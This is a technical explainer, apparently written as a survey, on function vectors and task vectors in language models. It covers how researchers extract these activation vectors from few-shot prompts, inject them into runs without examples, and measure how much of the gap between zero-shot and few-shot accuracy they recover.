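# Function vectors and task vectors: how much few-shot accuracy they recover without examples

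## The gap between zero-shot and few-shot accuracy

Function vectors and task vectors are lists of numbers that researchers take from inside a language model while it reads worked examples of a task. When they put such a vector back into the model during a run without the examples, the model often does the task anyway. The vectors come from research on in-context learning, which means doing a task from examples in the prompt with no change to the model's weights (the numbers set by training). Each example, called a demonstration, pairs an input with its correct output. Few-shot accuracy is accuracy with demonstrations in the prompt. On many simple tasks, it is far higher than zero-shot accuracy, which is accuracy without them.

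In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on antonyms in three ways. First, they gave it ten pairs of opposites followed by a new word. Second, they gave it a bare query, which contains only the new word and the punctuation around it, with no name or description of the task. Third, they gave it the bare query again, but partway through the computation they added a vector that they had averaged from runs with ten demonstrations.

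| Run | Text in the prompt | Change inside the model | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten demonstrations | happy → sad, simple → difficult, (eight more pairs), good → | none | bad |
| Bare query | good → | none | usually something else |
| Bare query with a vector | good → | antonym vector added at one layer | often bad |

(The arrows are for legibility. Todd and colleagues put "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each output.)

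With the function vector, GPT-J gave the right antonym for 48.2% of queries that had no examples in the prompt. A cruder vector, the model's average internal state at a single layer, got 24.3%. The 48.2% is measured only on words whose antonym GPT-J found when given ten examples, so few-shot accuracy on that set is 100% by construction. Across six word tasks, including capital cities, plurals and French translation, accuracy under the same restriction was 5.5% without examples or the function vector and 57.5% with the function vector.

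A bare query sometimes does better. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) also tested GPT-J on antonyms, with a different word list and an arrow as the separator. The model got 43% right from the bare query, 68% with a task vector and 78% with demonstrations. On the same words, LLaMA 13B got 19% from the bare query, 74% with the vector and 80% with demonstrations. So the gap for a given task varies with the model, the test words and the punctuation.

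### From the prompt to the next word

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It estimates the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. In most experiments on activation vectors, the answer is a single word, and the model is scored as correct if the right token has the highest probability.

Between the prompt and that probability lies a stack of layers, 28 of them in GPT-J. Every token position carries a running vector up through the stack (4,096 numbers long in GPT-J), and each layer adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. Todd and colleagues write its value at the last token, after layer $\ell$, as

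$$\mathbf{h}_{\ell} = \mathbf{h}_{\ell-1} + m_{\ell} + \sum_{j} a_{\ell j}$$

Here $m_{\ell}$ is the output of a small network that works on one position at a time, and each $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of one attention head. An attention head copies information from earlier positions into the current one. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, describe a head's contribution as a weighted sum, $\sum_i p_i\, v(\mathbf{x}_i)$. The head computes a vector $v(\mathbf{x}_i)$ from the current position and each earlier one, multiplies each vector by a weight $p_i$, where the weights add up to one, and adds the total to the current position's stream. GPT-J has 16 heads in each layer, 448 in all. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream at the last position into one score per vocabulary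 token, and the scores become probabilities.

The last token of the prompt is the same arrow or colon with or without demonstrations, and only attention heads carry information between positions. Any information about the demonstrations at the last position must therefore have come through the heads, so researchers look for a trace of the task in the heads' output there. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so researchers can add to it too. Injection means either adding a vector to the stream at some layer, $\mathbf{h}'_{\ell} = \mathbf{h}_{\ell} + \mathbf{v}$, or overwriting the stream with the vector. The remaining layers then run as usual.

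Injecting a vector means changing the model's activations at a given layer while it runs, which text-only APIs don't allow. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from models with downloadable weights, such as GPT-J, Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

### Why a bare query fails

A wrong answer to a bare query can have at least three causes, and they call for different repairs.

A zero-shot prompt may not specify the task. The word "good" followed by an arrow could ask for an opposite, a synonym, a French translation or a capital letter. Ordinary sentences can be ambiguous too. GPT-J continued *The word "limitless", means* with "without limits", which is a reasonable completion. When Todd and colleagues added the antonym vector, it continued with "finite". Across all their test words, the antonym appeared within five tokens in 1.5% of cases without the vector and 55.2% with it. The 1.5% therefore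 doesn't measure how many antonyms GPT-J has learned.

Demonstrations can also be ambiguous about the task. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built prompts in which two thirds of the demonstrations fitted more than one task, such as both changing letters and copying the input. The attention heads that supply the function vector put more weight on the demonstrations that fitted only one task. This bias was stronger when information could flow between demonstrations than when the researchers blocked it.

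A second cause is the form of the answer. Suppose the task is to label film reviews "positive" or "negative". A model that reads a review alone might reply "great", or carry on with the review, and score zero without having misjudged the film. Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, measured how much of the few-shot gain comes from this source. They sorted each output into one of three groups: answers outside the set of labels, answers that meant a valid label but in a wording the scoring script did not accept, and valid labels in an accepted wording. Then they compared each answer before and after adding five demonstrations. For the label set, the gain is

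$$\frac{n(\text{outside} \to \text{valid}) - n(\text{valid} \to \text{outside})}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of test items and each $n$ counts only the answers that were correct while they were valid. They computed the gain from wording in the same way. What remains is the gain in discrimination, meaning answers that moved from a wrong valid label to the right one, minus those that moved the other way.

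Across four instruction-tuned models and nine classification datasets, label set and wording always contributed gains, which made up a large part of the total. Discrimination changed inconsistently, falling for at least one model on every dataset. The zero-shot prompts already included an instruction, so they mostly conveyed the task but not the permitted answers. When Long and colleagues listed the labels in the instruction, they got about the same improvement as from demonstrations. The result applies only to randomly chosen demonstrations. Demonstrations that resembled the test item did improve discrimination.

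Other experiments also suggest that demonstrations strongly affect which words a model considers as answers, which can help or hurt accuracy. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min et al., 2022) compared demonstrations that had random labels from the correct set with demonstrations that had random English words as labels. For models that predict the label from the input, the random words lowered accuracy by a further 5 to 16 percentage points. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) used nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex". The models put 42–67% of their probability on the nonsense words in the demonstrations and under 0.2% on "dog", which was not in them. When every demonstration had the same label, accuracy fell to 12% or less, even if the label was a sensible one.

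The remaining possibility is that the model lacks the rule. If someone assigns labels by a private code, rewording a query without examples won't produce the right labels, because the code isn't in the weights. Clear cases are hard to find in large language models because nobody knows everything in their training text, but researchers can build one. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers from scratch on regression problems of the form $y = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$, drawing a new $\mathbf{w}$ for every prompt. Such a network can learn during training how to estimate $\mathbf{w}$, but it can get the value for a particular prompt only from the demonstrations.

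In practice the causes mix, and demonstrations can also lower accuracy. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested Mathstral, a seven-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, on school word problems. It solved 83.8% of them from the problem text alone, but at most 74.2% when the prompt included between one and sixteen worked solutions from the dataset. A word problem states its own task, and Mathstral writes out its reasoning without prompting, so the solutions had little to add. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that having to match their style and format interfered. The solutions did help a general-purpose Llama model of similar size, raising its accuracy from 67.3% to as much as 80.3%. Instruction tuning seems to matter. In *FewMMBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that read both images and text, instruction-tuned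 models gained little or nothing from four or eight demonstrations, while some base models gained more than ten points. When a model gains nothing from demonstrations, there is no few-shot improvement for a function vector or task vector to recover.

### What one vector could repair

An activation vector may not address every cause of the gap equally well. The task and the list of permitted answers are the same for every query, so a single fixed vector could in principle supply either. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) traces poor zero-shot accuracy in classification to the hidden state at the last position, which lies far from the directions that produce the label words. Some attention heads move the state towards those directions, and others turn it towards the correct label.

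In *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*, Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026) found a similar division within a single vector. They split it into a part that raises all the candidate labels together, a part that favours one label over the others, and a remainder. On two classification tasks with two labels each, adding only the shared part substantially changed the models' preference for label words over the rest of the vocabulary, but hardly changed their choice between the two labels. The part that favours one label did change that choice. This is decent evidence that one vector can address different causes of the gap to different degrees. It is weaker evidence about how the model works internally, because Horiba and colleagues used the label words to define the parts, and adjusting a vector along random directions sometimes improved accuracy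 too.

The hard case is a rule the model lacks, because the vector would have to carry the rule itself. Todd and colleagues prove that a vector cannot carry even the antonym rule as a fixed step from each word to its opposite. Let $\mathbf{w}$ and $\mathbf{w}'$ represent two words that are each other's opposites, and suppose that adding $\mathbf{v}$ to either word gives the other. Then $\mathbf{w} + \mathbf{v} = \mathbf{w}'$ and $\mathbf{w}' + \mathbf{v} = \mathbf{w}$, which together give $\mathbf{v} = 0$, so the two words would be the same. Yet the antonym vector works in both directions, so the layers above the injection point must be finding the opposite. The vector only triggers that procedure, and would have nothing to trigger in a model whose layers lacked it.

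A vector can carry some of the content of a new rule, at least in a three-layer network trained only on rules of that form. In the regression networks of Yang, Lin and colleagues, inserting a vector taken after the demonstrations into a run without them reduced the mean squared error to about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for a guess made without any information about the task.

### Origin and names

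Two groups published the idea independently in October 2023. Hendel and colleagues took the residual stream at the last token, at one layer, and called it a task vector. Todd and colleagues summed the average outputs of a few attention heads, chosen for their causal effect, and called the result a function vector. Liu and colleagues followed in November with in-context vectors, which they build from contrasting pairs of texts. According to *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (2024), they add the vector at all layers and every token position. Later authors often use the names interchangeably. For example, *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) refers to "steering vectors (also known as task vectors or function vectors)". "Activation vector" is a safer general term because it identifies the space the vector is in.

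Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) had already used the term "task vector" in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* for a difference between two sets of weights, $\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$, where $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ are the weights of a model before fine-tuning (further training on one task) and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ are the weights after it. Adding $\tau$ to the original weights yields the fine-tuned model. Hendel and colleagues say in a footnote that they overload the term. The weight-space sense is still in use, for example in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025), so a paper with "task vector" in its title may use either sense. Making a weight-space vector requires training, and applying it changes the model's weights, whereas an activation vector of the 2023 kind needs no training and leaves the weights unchanged.

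The 2023 papers leave two questions open, and the answers to both depend on the task. The first is how much of the gap between zero-shot and few-shot accuracy activation vectors close, and on which tasks. The second is what we can infer about the abilities the model already had when a vector closes the gap or fails to.

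## Extracting and injecting the vector

At the last token of a prompt with demonstrations, the residual stream reflects both the task and the query that ends the prompt. By the middle layers, it may already reflect the answer. If researchers copied that state into a run on the same query, a correct response would prove little. Every extraction method therefore needs a way to remove the query's influence. Hendel and colleagues extract the vector with an unrelated query, while Todd and colleagues average over many queries and keep only the output of a few attention heads.

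### Task vectors: overwriting the state at one layer

Let $S$ be the demonstrations, $x$ the real query and $T([S, x])$ the model's output. Hendel and colleagues propose that in-context learning has two stages,

$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \mathcal{A}(S))$$

The early layers compress the demonstrations into a vector $\boldsymbol{\theta} = \mathcal{A}(S)$, and the later layers apply $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ to the query. To test the idea, they force the stages apart:

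1. Write a prompt with the demonstrations, a dummy query $x'$ and an arrow. In their example the demonstrations pair foods with colours (apple → red, lime → green) and the dummy query is "plum".
2. Run the model and record the residual stream at the final arrow after layer $L$. This is the task vector, $\boldsymbol{\theta} = \mathbf{h}_L([S, x'])$.
3. Start a new run on the real query and an arrow alone, such as "corn →".
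4. At layer $L$, replace the arrow's state with the task vector: $\mathbf{h}_L \leftarrow \boldsymbol{\theta}$.
5. Let the remaining layers run and read off the most probable next token.

Step 4 deletes everything the arrow's state held about corn. The model can still answer because attention heads in the later layers can attend to the token "corn", which has its own residual stream. The demonstrations aren't in the prompt, so the heads can't attend to them.

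The dummy query keeps the real query's answer out of the vector, since heads in the first $L$ layers can attend to the query. If the extraction prompt ended in "corn", the vector might already encode "yellow". Hendel and colleagues also tried keeping the real query and blocking attention to it, but accuracy was poor.

The choice of $L$ matters a great deal. Before the first layer, the arrow's state contains nothing from the demonstrations, so replacing it has the same result as running the query alone. After the last layer, the state completely determines the output, so the model would give the colour of a plum whatever the query was. A useful layer is late enough for the task to have reached the arrow and early enough for the model still to look up the input. Hendel and colleagues tried a range of layers on a development set (items kept apart from the test items) and used the best one. Averaged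 over their 18 tasks, accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in LLaMA models with 32, 40 and 60 layers.

A task vector made this way still contains some information about the dummy query. To measure this effect, Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors for each task in LLaMA 7B, varying both the demonstrations and the dummy query. Vectors for the same task were closer to each other than to vectors for other tasks, so the dummy query has only a modest influence.

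They also injected the vector from one task into a prompt containing demonstrations of another. When the demonstrations showed the next letter of the alphabet and the vector came from a task of converting letters to upper case, the model gave the upper-case letter 77% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, the output matched the vector's task 78% and 95% of the time. The later layers could have used the demonstrations directly in these runs, but they mostly used the state at the arrow.

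### Function vectors: adding the output of a few heads

Todd and colleagues look for the attention heads that bring the task to the last token, and build the vector from those heads alone:

1. For each task $t$, collect a set $P_t$ of 100 prompts, each with ten demonstrations and a query that the model answers correctly. Average the output of each head at the last token. For head $j$ in layer $\ell$ this gives
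$$\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$
2. Make 25 further ten-demonstration prompts per task and shuffle the outputs among the inputs, so that the demonstrations no longer show a consistent rule. Call such a prompt $\tilde{p}$.
3. Run the model on $\tilde{p}$, but replace the output of one head with its average from step 1. Measure how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rises:
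$$\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$
CIE stands for causal indirect effect, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$.
4. Repeat for every head. Average each head's effect over all shuffled prompts and all tasks to get its average indirect effect (AIE).
5. Take the set $\mathcal{A}$ of heads with the highest AIE and sum their averages for the task. The sum is the function vector:
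$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$
6. Add $v_t$ to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way up the model: $\mathbf{h}'_{\ell} = \mathbf{h}_{\ell} + v_t$.

Todd and colleagues use the same heads for every task, and only the heads' averages change. They use 10 heads in GPT-J, 20 in Llama 2 7B, 50 in Llama 2 13B and 100 in Llama 2 70B, roughly in proportion to the total number of heads. They inject the vector at layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J and layer 26 of 80 in Llama 2 70B. Later work has largely kept these settings. For example, *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* uses 20 heads and layer 11 for both Llama 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B, which have the same number of heads.

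Shuffled prompts make step 3 a stricter test than bare queries would, because they still show the format and the kind of word that counts as an answer. That alone helps a lot. Across the six word tasks, GPT-J gets 39.1% right with shuffled demonstrations, compared with 5.5% from a bare query. A head that only made city names more likely would add little to a prompt that already lists ten cities, so a high AIE should mean that the head carries information about the relation between input and output. The test doesn't fully isolate that relation, because models can guess some tasks even from shuffled labels.

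Each head has only a small effect on its own. The largest AIE in GPT-J is about 0.053, meaning that the best head raises the probability of the right answer by about five percentage points. In Llama 2 70B the largest is about 0.037. The vector is strong because it sums the outputs of several heads. For most tasks in GPT-J, the gain levels off at around ten heads, though a few tasks keep improving with more.

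The sum combines outputs from several layers, but step 6 adds it at a single layer. Todd and colleagues justify this by noting that every head writes into the same residual stream, and that earlier researchers had swapped adjacent transformer layers with little effect. But accuracy is highest when they add the vector in the early or middle layers, and it drops sharply about two thirds of the way up the model, another sign that the layers above the injection point compute the answer. For answers of several words, they add the vector at the last prompt token and again at each generated token.

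The ranking takes a lot of compute. GPT-J has 448 heads, and testing each one on 25 shuffled prompts for each of 18 tasks takes about 200,000 runs of the model. Researchers only have to do this once per model if they use the same heads for every task.

### Why similar vectors score so differently

Before building function vectors, Todd and colleagues tried a method much closer to a task vector. They averaged the whole residual stream at the last token over many prompts with demonstrations, then added the average to a run on a query without demonstrations. Across six tasks, GPT-J got 9.5% right with this layer average, only slightly more than the 5.5% it got without a vector. Hendel and colleagues also use the whole state at one layer, but their models, which include GPT-J, keep around 80–90% of the accuracy they reach with demonstrations.

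| | Task vector | Layer average | Function vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | whole state at the last token | whole state at the last token | output of a few heads at the last token |
| How it removes the query | dummy query | average over prompts | average over prompts |
| Injection | replaces the state | adds to the state | adds to the state |
| Layer | best on a development set | about a third of the depth | about a third of the depth |
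| Prompt format | arrow | "Q:" and "A:" | "Q:" and "A:" |

Differences in how the two figures were calculated explain little of this gap. The 9.5% was measured only on words that GPT-J gets right with ten demonstrations, so it is a share of few-shot accuracy and roughly comparable with the 80–90%.

The choice between adding and replacing probably explains much more. Here is a simplified picture. Suppose every last-token state at a given layer contains a common part $\mathbf{c}$, whatever the prompt. The state for a bare query is then $\mathbf{c} + \mathbf{q}(x)$, where $\mathbf{q}(x)$ depends on the query, and the average state from prompts with demonstrations is $\mathbf{c} + \mathbf{t}$, where $\mathbf{t}$ depends on the task. The two kinds of injection give

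$$\text{replacing: } \mathbf{c} + \mathbf{t} \qquad\qquad \text{adding: } 2\mathbf{c} + \mathbf{q}(x) + \mathbf{t}$$

Each layer of a transformer rescales the residual stream before using it, so the effect of $\mathbf{t}$ depends on its size relative to the rest of the stream. Adding a whole state doubles the common part and makes $\mathbf{t}$ relatively smaller. It also keeps $\mathbf{q}(x)$, which may already favor a wrong continuation. For instance, given only "Sunday" or "December", GPT-J tends to repeat the word.

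A function vector avoids most of this problem even though it is added, because it leaves out the bulk of the state. Another remedy is to subtract a baseline. In mean-difference extraction, researchers average the state over prompts with demonstrations, average it again over prompts that don't convey the task, and take the difference. If the second set consists of bare queries with average state $\mathbf{c} + \bar{\mathbf{q}}$, the vector is $\mathbf{t} - \bar{\mathbf{q}}$, and adding it to a new bare query gives

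$$\mathbf{c} + \mathbf{t} + (\mathbf{q}(x) - \bar{\mathbf{q}})$$

Adding a mean difference to the state comes close to replacing the state with an average, but it keeps whatever distinguishes this query from the average one. *Steerable but Not Decodable* uses mean differences on 12 tasks and six models. Injecting them routinely worked even when the researchers couldn't read the right answer from any intermediate layer by applying the model's final matrix to it.

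Adler and colleagues had a related problem when they chose heads by the size of their output without subtracting a baseline. This selected heads whose output is large for reasons unrelated to the task. Injecting vectors built from those heads produced no correct capital cities at any strength.

Prompts with shuffled demonstrations give more direct evidence that the layer average contains the task. When Todd and colleagues added the average to these prompts, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 39.1% to 79.5%, compared with 90.8% for the function vector. Shuffled prompts help the layer average in two ways that a bare query doesn't. They supply examples of suitable answers, and they have the same length and format as the prompts used to compute the average, so their states are presumably much closer to theirs.

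The injection layer also matters. The layer average gave 24.3% on antonyms when added at layer 12 of GPT-J, but the six-task comparison was apparently run at layer 9. Hendel and colleagues chose the layer using a development set. Wang and colleagues multiply the function vector by a strength $\alpha$ before adding it, and search over layers and strengths together. They tried strengths from 1 to 25 for the smallest Gemma 2 model and from 1 to 4 for the smallest Llama 3.2 model. Replacing a state, rather than adding to it, needs no strength factor. A score from the best of many settings isn't comparable with one from a fixed layer, even for the same vector.

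Prompt format and choice of tasks have smaller effects. Todd and colleagues took function vectors from their usual "Q:" and "A:" prompts and injected them into bare queries in 20 other formats. Accuracy averaged 40.0%, down from 57.5% in the original format, and varied widely between formats. On 34 additional tasks in the usual format, GPT-J got 46.1%. Hendel and colleagues include several tasks on single letters, and their arrow format already gets GPT-J to 43% on antonyms without a vector.

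Neither paper changes these factors one at a time, so their exact contributions can't be determined from the papers. But format and tasks shift the function vector's score by 10 to 20 points, and the gap is about 70, so the main cause is most likely adding a whole state at a layer not chosen for it. The 9.5% is therefore weak evidence about whether the state at one layer holds the task.

### How each demonstration contributes

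Todd and colleagues averaged across 100 prompts, so their method doesn't show how a single prompt produces a vector. Wang and colleagues summed the outputs of the function-vector heads on single prompts with three, five or ten demonstrations, and asked whether the sum breaks down into a part for each demonstration.

To isolate the part due to demonstration $i$, they blocked attention so that the last token could see only that demonstration and the query, and recorded the resulting vector $v_i$. Then they used least squares to fit the full vector as a weighted sum,

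$$v_{\text{FV}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

with one weight for each position in the prompt, shared across a whole batch of prompts. The fit was close. The average cosine similarity between the fitted and the actual vector was at least 0.925 (1 would mean the same direction), and the fit accounted for at least 87.5% of the variance. Injecting the fitted vector into bare queries also recovered most of the effect of the real one.

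This could have failed even though a head's output is a weighted sum by construction. The weights depend on the whole prompt, so hiding nine of ten demonstrations could have changed them in ways that no fixed set of $w_i$ would capture. Wang and colleagues also compared the fit with fits that used mismatched and scrambled parts, which did worse.

If the sum holds for each prompt, it also holds for the average over prompts. The function vector of Todd and colleagues is then roughly a weighted average over a thousand demonstrations, ten from each of 100 prompts. This would explain why the vector is so stable and why a few odd demonstrations do little harm.

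On ordinary tasks, the heads attend most to the latest demonstrations, but in ambiguous prompts they attend more to the ones that make the task clear. In one past-tense test, seven of the ten demonstrations were like "let → let", which also fits plain copying, and three were like "make → made", which rules copying out. When demonstrations were blocked from exchanging information, the three clear ones drew 32% of the attention, about what an equal split would give. With normal information flow, they drew 61%.

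To test whether this shift in attention improves the vector, Wang and colleagues separated where the heads attend from what they copy. They combined the attention pattern from a normal run with the content from a run in which demonstrations couldn't exchange information, or the reverse, and measured the accuracy of the resulting vectors. Using the normal attention pattern usually raised accuracy more, and more consistently, than using the normal content. So the comparison between demonstrations happens mostly in the lower layers, before the function-vector heads act, and affects which demonstrations those heads attend to. Although the vector is a simple sum, its terms may already reflect the other demonstrations. All of these tests used short mappings such as country to capital, with up to ten demonstrations and a preliminary check at twenty.

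### Which heads matter

Average indirect effect measures what happens when researchers supply a head's usual output. It doesn't show whether the model relies on that head when the prompt contains real demonstrations. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested this reliance in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* by disabling heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

Yin and Steinhardt compared function-vector heads with induction heads, the older explanation of in-context learning. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to whatever came after it, which lets the model continue a repeated pattern. They scored every head as both types and disabled the top-scoring ones by replacing each head's output with its average across all tasks. They ranked the function-vector heads on 26 tasks and measured accuracy with ten demonstrations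 on 19 others.

Disabling function-vector heads lowered accuracy much more than disabling induction heads, and the difference grew with model size. The two groups overlap somewhat, so a second round disabled only induction heads that weren't among the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this lowered accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads that weren't top induction heads still lowered it a lot. In the smallest model, the two kinds of heads mattered about equally.

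The importance of function-vector heads here is not very surprising, because the ranking selects heads that raise the probability of the right answer. The result for induction heads is more informative because it contradicts earlier studies. Yin and Steinhardt attribute the disagreement mainly to the measure used in those studies, which compared how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. By that measure, induction heads matter more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models.

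Function-vector heads and induction heads are related. In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues found that three of the ten heads in the function vector also behave like induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt followed Pythia models through training and saw induction heads appear after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, but they never saw the reverse. They suggest that the simpler induction mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one, but they haven't tested this by removing induction heads during training.

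Few heads have any measurable effect. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) reports that AIE scores are concentrated at zero, with a long tail of higher values. The same heads ranked highest when the researchers inserted outputs from open-ended questions into multiple-choice ones, so the ranking doesn't depend on a single prompt format.

The right heads don't always produce a working vector. Yin and Steinhardt restored most of the accuracy on shuffled prompts in most of their models by adding the function vector, but not in Pythia 2.8B. They suspect that its heads are too small, with 80 dimensions each compared with 128 in other models of about that size, but this is a guess based on a few models.

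### Faster selection, and injection at several layers

Some later methods avoid testing every head separately. Adler and colleagues rank heads from a single run of the model, using an estimate of each head's output with the baseline subtracted. Without the subtraction, only five or six of the top ten heads stay the same.

*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) adapts steps 1 to 6 to extract vectors from written instructions such as "Find the antonym". It replaces the shuffled demonstrations with unrelated text to which the model assigns about the same probability as the instruction. In the best models, these vectors raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20% to above 50%.

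In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) kept this set-up but changed two steps. They tested 47 tasks on three instruction-tuned models of three to eight billion parameters, using 20 heads in the main comparison.

Their first change is to how they choose heads. They use layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the network from the correct answer and assigns each component a share of the credit. They then pick the heads whose attention to the instruction's key words, such as "country" in "Predict the country of the capital city", receives the most credit. This takes one forward and one backward pass per prompt, while AIE needs a forward pass for every head, and it was about 500 times faster on the same graphics card. Accuracy on bare queries was higher in every model, by up to 19 percentage points.

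The new method's gain in accuracy depends on using the same heads for all tasks. With one shared set, only the new method's vectors worked for capitalisation and translation. When Pham and colleagues chose heads separately for each task, AIE did about as well. The problem is that averaging AIE over many different tasks can leave out heads that only a few of them need. The new method also relies on key words that the researchers mark by hand, so it would need some adaptation for prompts made up only of demonstrations, which have no such words.

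Pham and colleagues also changed the injection, putting each head's average back at that head instead of adding one summed vector at one layer. This raised accuracy by up to 16 points and removed the need to search for the best layer. In one example, they tried to make a Llama model switch to Spanish after an English sentence. The model continued in English with AIE heads and a summed vector, but wrote in Spanish with both changes.

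For vectors taken from demonstrations, the case for spreading the injection across layers is weaker. Todd and colleagues had tried it in GPT-J, adding each head's average at that head's own layer. On bare queries, this matched injecting at a single layer on most of their six tasks, did better on past tenses and did worse on French translation. The difference might come from the models, the instructions or the heads, and no experiment has separated these. According to *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025), some methods that optimise their vectors also inject at many or all layers by default.

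## Scoring how much of the gap is closed

Accuracy with a vector means little without the accuracies on either side of it. If a model gets 70% right with a task vector, the vector may have done nearly all the work of the demonstrations or almost none of it. The recovery fraction combines the three accuracies into one number:

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{vector}} - A_{\text{zero-shot}}}{A_{\text{few-shot}} - A_{\text{zero-shot}}}$$

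$R$ is 0% when the vector leaves accuracy unchanged, 100% when it raises accuracy to the few-shot level, and negative when it lowers accuracy. Most papers report the three accuracies but not $R$.

Here are two tasks from the full results of Hendel and colleagues for GPT-J:

| Task | Bare query | Task vector | Demonstrations | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase a letter (A → a) | 0.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 46% |
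| Next letter (a → b) | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 120% |

For lowercasing, the vector adds 0.46 to the bare query's accuracy and demonstrations add 1.00, so $R = 0.46/1.00 = 0.46$. For the next-letter task, the vector adds 0.84 and demonstrations add 0.70, so $R = 0.84/0.70 = 1.2$.

A value above 100% means that the model did better with the vector than with demonstrations. This can happen because demonstrations can interfere as well as help. A prompt full of letter pairs may lead the model to copy the wrong letter, whereas the run with the vector contains only the query. The task vector beat demonstrations on this task in GPT-J, all three LLaMA models and Pythia 12B.

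The task-vector accuracies for GPT-J vary in steps of 2 percentage points, as they would with 50 test queries. If there were 50 queries, the 46% accuracy for lowercasing has a margin of error of about 14 points.

### Accuracy retained and gap closed

The 80–90% that Hendel and colleagues report is the share of few-shot accuracy that the task vector keeps. This share is always at least as high as $R$ when $R$ is below 100%, and it can be far higher. Write $b$ for zero-shot accuracy divided by few-shot accuracy. Then

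$$\frac{A_{\text{vector}}}{A_{\text{few-shot}}} = b + (1 - b)R$$

With no vector, the model retains a share $b$ of its few-shot accuracy. When $b$ is near zero, the share of accuracy retained and the share of the gap closed are about the same. Averaged over the 18 tasks of Hendel and colleagues, LLaMA 13B scores 15% with the query alone, 79% with the vector and 87% with demonstrations. With the vector, it retains 91% of its few-shot accuracy and closes 90% of the gap.

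On text classification, the share of few-shot accuracy retained can be much higher than the share of the gap closed. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Choi and Sohn, 2026) tested LLaMA-3.1-8B on eight datasets with about 30 demonstrations. Average accuracy was 63.48% zero-shot, 70.75% with a task vector and 82.66% few-shot. With the vector, the model retained 86% of its few-shot accuracy, similar to the result for single words. But zero-shot accuracy was already 77% of few-shot accuracy, so the vector closed only 38% of the gap.

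### Choices that move the score

The zero-shot prompt sets the bottom of the gap, and a bare query usually leaves a wider gap than a prompt that names the task. The starting prompt can also change how much of the gap a vector closes. On the six word tasks of Todd and colleagues, the function vector closes 55% of the gap when they add it to bare queries in GPT-J. When they add the same vector to prompts with shuffled demonstrations, it closes 85% of the gap those prompts leave. The starting prompt can also change which vector works better. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* reports that vectors taken from instructions work well on zero-shot prompts but poorly on shuffled ones, where vectors taken from demonstrations do better.

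$R$ depends on how many demonstrations are used to measure few-shot accuracy. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, gave Gemma 2 2B patterns of arbitrary words in which the third word repeats the first. The model completed 1% of the patterns correctly with no demonstrations, 17% with one and 99% with ten. A function vector raised zero-shot accuracy to 86%. $R$ is therefore 87% when few-shot accuracy is measured with ten demonstrations and 531% when it is measured with one.

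*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that an injected task vector works like a single representative demonstration. In Wessel's experiment, an ordinary single demonstration helped far less than the vector did. However, Wessel averaged the vector over many ten-demonstration prompts and multiplied it by 25, which gave it advantages that no single demonstration has.

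The choice of test queries also affects the score. Todd and colleagues keep only queries that the model gets right with ten demonstrations, so few-shot accuracy is 100%, accuracy with the vector equals the share of it retained, and $R$ can't exceed 100%. They report that accuracy with the function vector hardly changes when they include the other queries. $R$ can still change, because few-shot accuracy on the full set is below 100%, which makes the gap smaller. The filter also excludes any query that the model gets right only with the vector. In a separate experiment without the filter, Llama 2 70B named the capital of the last country in a list 91% of the time with a function vector and 81% of the time with ten demonstrations.

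Researchers also differ in what they count as a correct answer:

- **First token only.** Todd and colleagues check only the first token when an answer has several. The model then gets credit for "San" whether it was about to write San José or San Salvador. Hendel and colleagues avoid the problem by using only answers of one token.
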